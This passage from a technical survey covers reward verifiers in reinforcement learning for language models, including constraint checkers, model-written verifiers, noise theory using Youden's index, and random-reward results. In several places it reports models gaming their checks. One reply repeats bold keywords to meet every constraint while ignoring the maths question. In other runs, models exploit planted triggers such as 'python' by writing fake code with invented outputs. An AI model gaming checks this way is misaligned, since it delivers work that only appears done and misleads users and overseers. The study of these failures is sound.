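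### What training on these checks does

Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO, rewarding it for each constraint it met. The training prompts used IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench. They also tried adding a reward model to score general quality. They changed the reward only for responses that met at least some constraints, adding 1 if the quality score was above a threshold and subtracting 0.5 if it wasn't.

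| Benchmark | Before training | Constraint reward | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types seen in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (unseen types) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints improved compliance with unseen ones by 19 points, but the score for general answers fell by 12. Scores on maths and knowledge tests changed much less (GSM8K, for example, fell from 84.3 to 83.2). Because the checks reward only compliance with the constraints, a model can earn the full reward while its answers get worse.

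The reward model prevented most of the damage to general answers, but most of the improvement on unseen constraints also disappeared. The team calls the combined approach a good balance, but that seems too favorable given the drop from 44.6 to 30 on IFBench. A different threshold or weighting might give a better compromise.

Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though the benchmark prompts contain no more than three. Training on a different range of values from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently gave lower scores than training on the tested range. A wider range that included the tested values worked as well as the tested range or better.

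The team also used the same checks to build DPO pairs, matching a chosen response that met every constraint with a rejected response that missed at least one. Starting from the same model, DPO reached 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.7%. The gap was much smaller on IFBench, where DPO scored 29.3% and GRPO 30.6%. The DPO responses came from five other models, while GRPO trained on the model's own outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO works better with fresh outputs from the model being trained, so the source of the responses may explain part of the gap.

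*VerIF* (2025) uses code to check constraints such as length and an LLM judge to check content and style. A model trained with both scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72% on CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. Without the LLM judge, the scores fell to 74.7% and 59%. Without the code checks, they were 76.2% and 73%, so the code checks helped on IFEval but not on CFBench.

### A bad answer that meets every constraint

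An output from Pyatkin and colleagues shows how much a reply's quality can differ from its compliance with constraints. The prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. For every yuan the shop takes off the price, it sells 25 more pots a day. The user asks which price cut maximizes daily profit and what that profit is. The reply must also use "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", highlight at least six sections and contain at least 972 words.

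The trained model kept repeating those five words in bold and never mentioned flowers or money. Each cycle has six words because "interview" appears twice, so 162 repetitions make 972 words and meet every constraint. A checker that tests only the constraints would give this output full marks, and the reply could become the chosen response in a preference pair.

A repetition filter would catch it, but not 972 words of varied prose about job interviews that included the same keywords. Answer matching would catch both. If the price falls by $x$ yuan, the daily profit is

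$$(40-x)(20+25x),$$

which is highest at $x = 19.6$, where it is 10,404 yuan. Neither reply contains these numbers. If the user had asked for a short story with the same keywords, there would be no number to look for.

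## Checks written by language models

The checks described so far depend on something people prepared in advance, such as an answer key, a test suite or a fixed list of constraint types. New tasks often have none of these, especially when a developer collects them from real use or has a model invent them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that a self-improving system can't learn from such a task until someone writes a verifier for it, which is slow and expensive. Even repairing existing tests takes a lot of work. To produce SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks and rejected 68.3% of them.

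Alternatively, a language model can write the verifier from the task description. The developer runs the program on outputs known to be good or bad and discards it if its verdicts are wrong. Otherwise, the developer freezes it so that the same program judges every output throughout training. The verifier is still rule-based because no model judges the outputs, but its rules reflect anything the model misunderstood when writing them.

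### AutoIF

*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoIF, an early system of this kind for instructions that code can check, such as "Keep your response under 20 characters in length". The team wrote a few instructions by hand and had a model rewrite them into many more. For each instruction, the model wrote several checking functions and several test cases, each a sample response with its correct verdict. AutoIF kept a function only if it ran and gave the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and kept a test case only if more than half of the functions gave the expected verdict on it. The model then described each function in words, and a second model removed any instruction that contradicted the description.

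The team attached the surviving instructions to real user requests. Some combinations made no sense, such as a news article of two words, so the model scored each one from 1 to 10 and the team dropped those below 8. In each preference pair, the chosen response had passed more than half of the functions and the rejected response had failed all of them. The team left out responses that passed some functions but no more than half.

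In one set of experiments, Qwen2-72B-Instruct both wrote the checks and was the model being trained. Its score rose from 77.1% to 80.2% on IFEval and from 62.9% to 67.5% on FollowBench, where a language model judges more open-ended instructions. A smaller model trained on data from Qwen2-72B scored 2.2 to 3.8 points lower when none of the filters were used.

However, the same model writes the functions and the test cases, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other. Suppose the instruction is "Answer in exactly two sentences" and every function counts full stops. The model might write one test case that should pass, "I like tea. I drink it daily.", and one that should fail, "I like tea." The functions get both right, and describing them as "the response must have two sentences" doesn't contradict the instruction. Yet they reject "Dr. Lee likes tea. She drinks it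 daily.", which has three full stops, and accept "Tea costs $3.50.", which has two.

### Requirements the task never made

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes occur in checks for agent tasks. They used 222 tasks from six benchmarks, covering calls to software tools, changes to the state of an app or database, and code edits. For each task, a model received the instruction and the environment, as a solver would, but wrote a verifier instead of a solution. The team then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden test cases. Valid solutions made up 1,566 of these, and many used a different method from the reference solution. The rest were ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

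All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Acceptance of valid solutions averaged 79.2% on tool calls, where there is less room for variation, but 40.2% on code and 27.7% on tasks that change an app or database.

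In one of the tasks, the agent has to submit a credit card application for a bank customer and record the reason for a closure. It may also look up the customer's history of disputed charges, which doesn't change any data. GPT-6 Astra left this lookup off its verifier's list of permitted operations, and the verifier rejected anything unlisted as an unrelated change. It therefore rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden tests, because they all included the lookup.

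The model had tried to test its verifier, but its sample solution didn't include the query either. The test failed because the model had used up its 20 permitted runs of the environment, not because of the missing query. The model submitted the verifier while acknowledging that the testing was incomplete.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers, all written by GPT-6 Astra, and found similar invented requirements in all of them. One counted a customer's office items with a keyword list that omitted headphones. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that the invented requirement happened to allow. In the other eight, no test had shown the verifier accepting a complete solution. The team selected these verifiers to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each mistake is.

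In records from nine models, verifiers that rejected every output accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's wrong rejections. These verifiers do less damage in training than their error rate suggests, because a task on which every output fails provides no training signal. The task is wasted, but the model learns nothing false from it. A developer may, however, mistake the task for a very hard one and spend more computation on it. A verifier that accepts one route to the goal and rejects another is more harmful, because the resulting pairs of accepted and rejected outputs teach the model to avoid a legitimate method.

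Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high did not solve the problem. Its combined score for acceptance and rejection rose by 0.5 points in one agent framework and fell by 1.3 in another. In the first framework, it used up its test runs on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort. Yin and colleagues recommend reserving some runs for the finished verifier and testing it on solutions that differ in ways the task allows, but they did not measure how much this helps.

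### Too strict and too lenient

Zhang and colleagues found the same strictness on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their system, Veritas, has a coding agent write the verifier, and gives it a list of the evidence the verifier will receive and nine principles for writing checks. For tasks where the verifier can see the messages and actions of the agent being checked, Veritas also provides a library of rules from fields such as banking and law. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, the verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of the incomplete or corrupted solutions that the official tests rejected.

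The official tests more often made the opposite mistake of accepting faulty solutions. The team altered the reference solutions in 133 ways, for example by cutting the script short or changing a number in an output file, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. A manual review found that 10 of those 44 did not meet all the requirements. This comparison was unlikely to show that the official tests were too strict, because the team excluded any task whose tests rejected the reference solution. However, the team's audit of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, found 91 suspected faults that made its checks too lenient and 29 that made them too strict. Human-written tests can still be too strict, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

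One reason for the difference may be that bad examples are easier to obtain than good ones. Anyone can test a verifier on an attempt that does nothing, but testing it on a correct solution requires solving the task first. Before anyone has solved the task, Veritas has the agent rewrite a verifier that crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, but it has no matching step for one that rejects a correct attempt.

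Giving the model more information can make it even stricter. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Veritas's agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The same coding agent without any of Veritas's additions scored 0.56. Veritas without the nine principles, which tell the model to check outcomes and not incidental details, scored 0.25. The model wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts.

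A good check sometimes needs an input with a known correct answer. In one scientific task, the agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files contained a placeholder program that always returned the centre of the plate. An ordinary coding agent wrote a verifier that tested the program on signals from an undamaged plate and accepted any point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's verifier simulated damage at three chosen points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and required an answer within 3 cm of the damage. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed.

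Generated checks can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block wrong patches that the existing tests accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Rajan examined six faulty tests from an earlier run and found a specific bug in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed what the function was supposed to do. The sample covers only 11 tasks and one model family, so 61.9% is a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere.

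An LLM judge did not reliably catch these mistakes. In the earlier run, it classified seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but when Rajan ran the tests, he found that only one had been. Results were much better when Rajan kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and the wrong patch failed it. In later work on the training data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, this produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches. But the method needs a reference solution, which new tasks often don't have.

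Gupta and Joshi conclude from such results that a verifier's tendency to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. For instance, code tests usually err by accepting incorrect programs, but the model-written tests in Rajan's experiment mostly erred by rejecting correct ones.

### A favourable case

Generated checks have worked much better for counterexamples in mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) started with 6,748 undergraduate theorems and removed one assumption at a time, which often makes a theorem false. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but removing "greater than 2" makes 2 a counterexample. A program verifies that answer by checking that 2 is prime and not odd.

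Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate Python verifier for each altered theorem, 12,376 in total, and the team kept 4,707 after screening. Of these, 2,389 had also accepted a counterexample that Gemini supplied. The team froze the verifiers and used them to train the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The model's success rate on new problems rose from 30% to between 46% and 49%, depending on how the team calculated the reward.

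One of the researchers then judged 177 of the trained models' answers by hand. The verifiers had accepted 101 of them, of which 99 were valid counterexamples, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid, for an accuracy of 97.7%. According to the paper, none of the four errors came from a faulty verifier. That claim is convincing for the two wrong rejections. In one, the instructions given to the model described the answer format incorrectly. In the other, the altered theorem was still true, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed.

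The two wrong acceptances are harder to excuse. One answer didn't contradict the theorem's conclusion, which is what the verifier is supposed to check. The other was a badly constructed mathematical object. Even if both count as verifier errors, the error rate is low, although with only 101 acceptances sampled, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

Several features made this domain easier than agent tasks. A theorem states its assumptions and conclusion, so the model writing the verifier doesn't have to infer what the task requires. The answer is a single line of Python in a stated format, which leaves little room for unexpected variations. Testing a proposed counterexample is usually much easier than finding one. The verifier tests the counterexample's properties directly, so any valid one can pass, including one that Gemini had not generated. The team could also discard the 62% of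 verifiers that failed screening, whereas a developer who needs to cover particular tasks can't be so selective. Zouak and colleagues note that their approach does not extend to areas such as topology, where a short program often can't decide whether an answer is right.

### Is the check independent?

Gemini wrote the verifiers for counterexamples, and a model from a different company trained on them. In AutoIF's self-training experiments, one model did both. A frozen program's rule doesn't change as the model trains, so in that respect the program is independent of the model. But if the same model wrote the program, it may contain the same misunderstandings as the outputs it checks.

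Suppose one model writes outputs for 100 tasks and misreads 10 of them. Another model writes the checks and also misreads 10, and each misread task has only one plausible wrong reading. If the two models' misreadings are unrelated, they will overlap on about one task. If the same model does both jobs, it may misread the same 10 tasks both times.

| | Unrelated misreadings | Same misreadings |
|---|---|---|
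| Outputs that pass | 82 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 1 | 10 |
| Right outputs that fail | 9 | 0 |

When the outputs and the check contain the same misreadings, every output passes, including all 10 wrong ones. When the misreadings are unrelated, the check looks worse because it rejects nine correct outputs, but it catches nine of the 10 wrong ones. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a self-written check is accurate.

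Using another model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading LLM judges was worth about two independent votes, because the judges made many of the same errors. Models that write checks may also share errors, though the study did not test this.

AutoIF offers only an indirect comparison. When GPT-4 prepared the training data for Qwen2-7B instead of Qwen2-72B doing so, the trained model's IFEval score rose from 46.6% to 59.5%, but its FollowBench score fell slightly, from 56.6% to 55.7%. GPT-4 was also the stronger model and did more than write the checks, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of independence. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained models on their generated verifiers.

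The risk is clearest when a model's own outputs serve as the answer key, as in methods that reward whichever answer the model gives most often. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising. A frozen program avoids this drift, but nothing in the training loop can reveal a mistake that the program and the model share.

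A little outside checking can make a large difference. Gupta and Joshi report that requiring a Lean proof of the most common answer gave almost the same results as training on the true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 on nine benchmarks. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems kept training from collapsing when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. People could similarly check generated verifiers by solving a sample of the tasks in different ways and seeing which solutions the verifiers reject.

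## What labelling errors do to the trained model

Labelling errors can affect the trained model in very different ways. Zhang's MBPP tests rewarded many wrong programs without measurably harming the model, while the fine-tuned maths verifier ended up rewarding gibberish. The number of errors explains only part of this difference, and whether the model can learn to cause them matters more.

### Random and systematic errors

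Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of error. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the output, $r^*$ the correct verdict and $r$ the check's verdict. The errors are random if

$$P(r \mid x, y, r^*) = P(r \mid r^*),$$

which means that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is right. They are systematic if the chance also depends on something else about the prompt or the output, such as its format.

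Systematic error rates can rise or fall during training as the model's answers change, while random error rates stay constant. Suppose one check rejects correct answers at random with a probability of one in seven. Another rejects every correct answer written as a decimal and accepts all others, and one in seven correct answers is a decimal. Both checks have a recall of 86%. If the model learns to stop writing decimals, the second check's recall rises to 100%, but nothing the model does can change the first check's recall.

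A rule-based verifier normally gives the same output the same verdict, so nearly all its errors are systematic by this definition. The theory of random errors is still useful, because a model can't always learn which property causes a mistake, or control that property.

### Youden's index

The true-positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. Youden's index is the difference between it and the false-positive rate (FPR):

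$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for one that passes right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong outputs more often than right ones.

To see why $J$ matters in GRPO, suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a share $p$ of the outputs is wrong. Right outputs earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so the mean reward is

$$\mu = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - pJ.$$

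After GRPO subtracts the mean reward $\mu$, the rewards of right outputs average $pJ$ and those of wrong ones average $-(1-p)J$, a difference of $J$ for any $p$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, so the average advantage of a right output exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$.

The strict answer check from the earlier pair example has a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.01, so its $J$ is 0.85. When 60% of outputs are right, the gap in advantage is about 1.70, compared with 2.04 for a perfect check, so the errors remove about a sixth of the signal.

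### When J is positive, zero or negative

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict the course of training. In the simplest version of their model, an answer is either right or wrong and a single number controls the odds. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A positive but low $J$ only slows learning. According to the paper, a model trained with a $J$ of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

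This conclusion assumes that the reward is pass or fail, the errors are random, the training steps are small, and each step uses fresh outputs from the current model. The model must also get the answer right occasionally, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. The formula leaves out the KL penalty, which many developers add to keep the model close to its starting point. With that penalty, the share of wrong answers settles above zero, at a level that depends on $J$, so noise can permanently lower accuracy even in this theory.

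The team tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with some of the verdicts deliberately flipped. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

| $J$ | Wrong programs that pass | Right programs that fail | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
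| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. The noisy runs were still behind when training ended, so Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would eventually have caught up. The collapse at −0.1 was surprisingly fast for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, which score zero when they exceed the length limit.

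At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the team warns that false positives are especially dangerous. But the formula implies that which error does more harm depends on how often the model is right. When most outputs are wrong, as they were here, a check that makes only false positives has a larger $\sigma$, and so a weaker signal, than one with the same $J$ that makes only false negatives. At the untrained model's accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is about 0.7 with the false positives and 1.6 with the false negatives. The order reverses once the model is right more than half the time, so the warning may apply mainly to hard tasks, at least for random errors.

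### Planted errors in an arithmetic check

Egashira and colleagues added random and systematic errors to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the correct answer to such a sum, so they could track each model's true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

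| Planted error | Qwen after training | OLMo after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use LaTeX's mark for a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
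| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the formatting that the check rejected and then improved almost as much as with a perfect check. Another check failed every answer in English, so almost every right answer failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, although more slowly. False negatives are worse when a model can't avoid them. For instance, if a check rejects everything from one subject, the model has no way to learn that subject.

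The team also describes the effect of random errors as a delay, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when half of its correct answers were marked wrong. More training might have closed that gap, but developers have to stop training at some point.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. With the 10% tolerance, almost every output passed by about step 50, which left GRPO with almost no learning signal. Accuracy plateaued but didn't collapse, because the tolerance still rewarded exactly correct answers.

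The two keywords had different effects because the model used them differently. To earn the reward for "Certainly", it opened with that word and then solved the problem mostly as usual, but for "python" it wrote something resembling Python code and made up the output. The general pattern was the same with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

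### Conditional advantage

The team measured this difference between triggers with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, such as a keyword, it is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs containing the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage each would receive from a perfect check. If four of eight outputs are right, for example, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger appears in three of the right outputs and one of the wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average.

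The researchers then planted about 60 different three-word triggers, one per training run of OLMo. Four of them show the pattern.

| Trigger | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

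Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread and led to a plateau. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, and otherwise tended to disappear. When the trigger was "Reason step by", which appears in the instructions, the model learned to repeat the instructions without solving anything.

Whether a model finds a trigger that fools the check also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a check that wrongly passed outputs containing that word worked as well as a perfect one. The base models did exploit the error, but not when the check passed such outputs only half the time.

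### Why a low error rate gave no protection

A check that accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one makes more mistakes than a check that accepts wrong answers only when they are too high. Yet models trained with the one-sided check did worse, especially OLMo. The team suggests that a one-sided tolerance pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate, while a symmetric one does not push it in either direction. Choosing the check with the lower error rate before training would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

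Youden's index, $J$, doesn't solve this problem. The checks with planted false positives never rejected a right answer, so $J$ was always 1 − FPR and could not become negative. Rad and colleagues' formula rules out a collapse in accuracy under those conditions, but accuracy did collapse with "python". The formula treats all wrong outputs alike, whereas the planted error rewarded one particular kind.

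A model starts on an approach before it has worked out the answer, so it can't simply choose to be right. Training makes it more likely to use the approaches that pass the check. At the start of training, Qwen's ordinary working passed about one time in five, while "python" passed every time. The check was accurate on nearly all of the first outputs, but "python" was an easier way to pass than doing the arithmetic.

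### The dispute over whether noise is harmless

Most of the evidence that training tolerates noise comes from experiments that flip the verifier's verdicts at random. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the verdicts flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when none were flipped.

Zhu and Kang object that real checks don't make errors at random. They varied the share of wrong references, using the model's own mistakes as the wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were, and they found no safe level of error.

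The model can easily match incorrect references of this kind. It earned 149% more reward on them than on correct references, while its reasoning became shorter. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training, which suggests that training had made it more likely to repeat its existing mistakes.

Using random numbers as references did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. GRPO gives the only passing output in a group a very large advantage, so even the few accidental matches that random numbers produce can have a strong effect.

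The formula based on $J$ also predicts poorly when all the reference answers are wrong. The verifier rejected every right answer and accepted some wrong ones, so $J$ was negative and the formula predicts collapse. Yet on single attempts the model did about as well as before training, or slightly better. This is probably because the verifier accepted only one wrong answer per question, and that answer differed between questions, so no single error pattern was rewarded on every question.

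Errors by real checkers can also waste training without teaching the model anything false. *TinyV* compared the verdicts of a rule-based checker and a language model during GRPO training. The rule-based checker more often marked every output for a prompt as wrong, which leaves GRPO with no difference in reward to learn from. This happened particularly early in training, when a group may contain only one or two correct answers and the checker can miss them all.

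#### Can more computation make up for errors?

If noise only slows learning, more computation should compensate for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on grade-school maths in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, flipped verdicts at random, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 outputs per prompt.

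According to the curve fitted for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, false-positive and false-negative rates of 40% each lower accuracy by about 18 points. Going from 8 to 32 outputs per prompt recovers only about 7 of those points. In a further test with equal rates of both errors, the model did better with 64 outputs per prompt and 30% error rates than with 4 outputs and no errors, so a less accurate verifier with more computation could beat an accurate one with very little.

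This is weaker evidence against Rad and colleagues' theory than it appears. The theory is about the number of training steps, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of outputs per step and always trained for one pass through the data. They also used a KL penalty, which in Rad and colleagues' analysis stops a noisy run from reaching the same accuracy as a clean one.

The paper also concludes that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues observed. The fitted curve gives little support for the paper's conclusion. It predicts that a false-positive rate of 30% would raise accuracy by more than 8 points over a perfect check, and that a false-negative rate of 27% would raise it by about 8. With only one run per setting, the curve can't reliably show which kind of error does more harm.

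#### What reconciles the results

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that most of the conflict disappears after accounting for the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular prompts, such as wrong references, lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, because the model can't spread them to other prompts.

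The training set-up explains some of the remaining differences. In one experiment, randomly flipping verdicts lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers trained for a fixed number of passes through the data with a KL penalty, and turned off clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. In a short test, turning clipping back on recovered about 6 points. How the flips are grouped also matters. In another study, flipping every verdict in 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual outputs lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

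Some results don't fit this pattern. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, although the corresponding $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. This is a concern because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model, and noise may do more harm to other models than it did in those studies.

### Correcting for known error rates

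A developer who knows the error rates can try to cancel them out. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. The backward correction replaces the reward with one that is right on average. For a pass-or-fail reward $r$, this means using

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

If 10% of wrong outputs pass and 30% of right ones fail, $J$ is 0.6, and the corrected reward is 1.5 for a pass and about −0.17 for a failure. The average reward is then 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect check. The correction also amplifies the remaining noise, so it becomes unstable when $J$ is small.

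With GRPO, the correction has to come after the advantages are computed. Subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another constant has no effect, because GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

The forward correction reweights the training updates and needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small model. When Cai and colleagues planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, their corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule's uncorrected reward.

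Both methods assume that all right outputs have the same chance of failing and all wrong ones the same chance of passing. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on the model's own wrong answers and supplied the true error rates, but neither it nor four other modified versions of GRPO reliably helped. When half of the references were wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct references.

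Egashira and colleagues tried using the perfect check for some training steps to counter errors that a model can trigger. When they used it for one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was in most cases only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. Few developers could use this remedy as it stands, since anyone with a perfect check would normally use it for every step.

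### Improvement from random rewards

Random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, even though a check that gives random verdicts has a $J$ of 0 and training on them should achieve nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the newer problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

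Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping. If one update can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tends to write code as part of its reasoning, which is associated with higher accuracy on MATH-500. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that code appeared in about 65% of the model's solutions before such training and over 90% afterwards. Writing code ruined accuracy in the arithmetic experiment, where the model made up the code's output.

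Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created new calculation problems that no model could have memorised, and found that only accurate rewards led to steady improvement on them.

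Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and they also found improvements in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced.

Some of the improvement may only reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training.

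The newest experiments make it harder to attribute all the gains from random rewards to memorised tests. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used the same stored outputs and random rewards for both, so any difference had to come from the models. On one set of outputs, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average, while the later one, which had received extra training on curated, task-focused data, gained 13.7. Mao and colleagues suggest that such a model has abilities it doesn't yet use reliably, and that random updates can sometimes bring them out.

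Results with random rewards varied greatly between runs. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the most successful run, but the average gain in its group of 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Finding the successful run requires testing against correct answers, so random rewards are not a practical substitute for checking answers.

The cause is still disputed, but the finding weakens a common kind of evidence. If accuracy rises after training with a new verifier, the verifier isn't necessarily the reason. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the result with those from training on random rewards and on format-only rewards, and testing more than one model family.

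### From reinforcement learning to preference pairs

The training results in this section come from reinforcement learning, and nearly all of them from training on fresh outputs. SkillWeave's online DPO also uses fresh outputs. Many developers instead train on a fixed set of pairs, and the results apply only partly to that method.

The rule about the sign of $J$ does carry over for random errors. The earlier section on pairs measured the useful signal as $1 - a - b$, where $a$ is the share of chosen outputs that are wrong and $b$ the share of rejected outputs that are right. In terms of $J$, with $\mu$ again the share of outputs that pass,

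$$1 - a - b = J\,\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

The fraction is always positive, so pairs favour right outputs on balance exactly when $J$ is positive.

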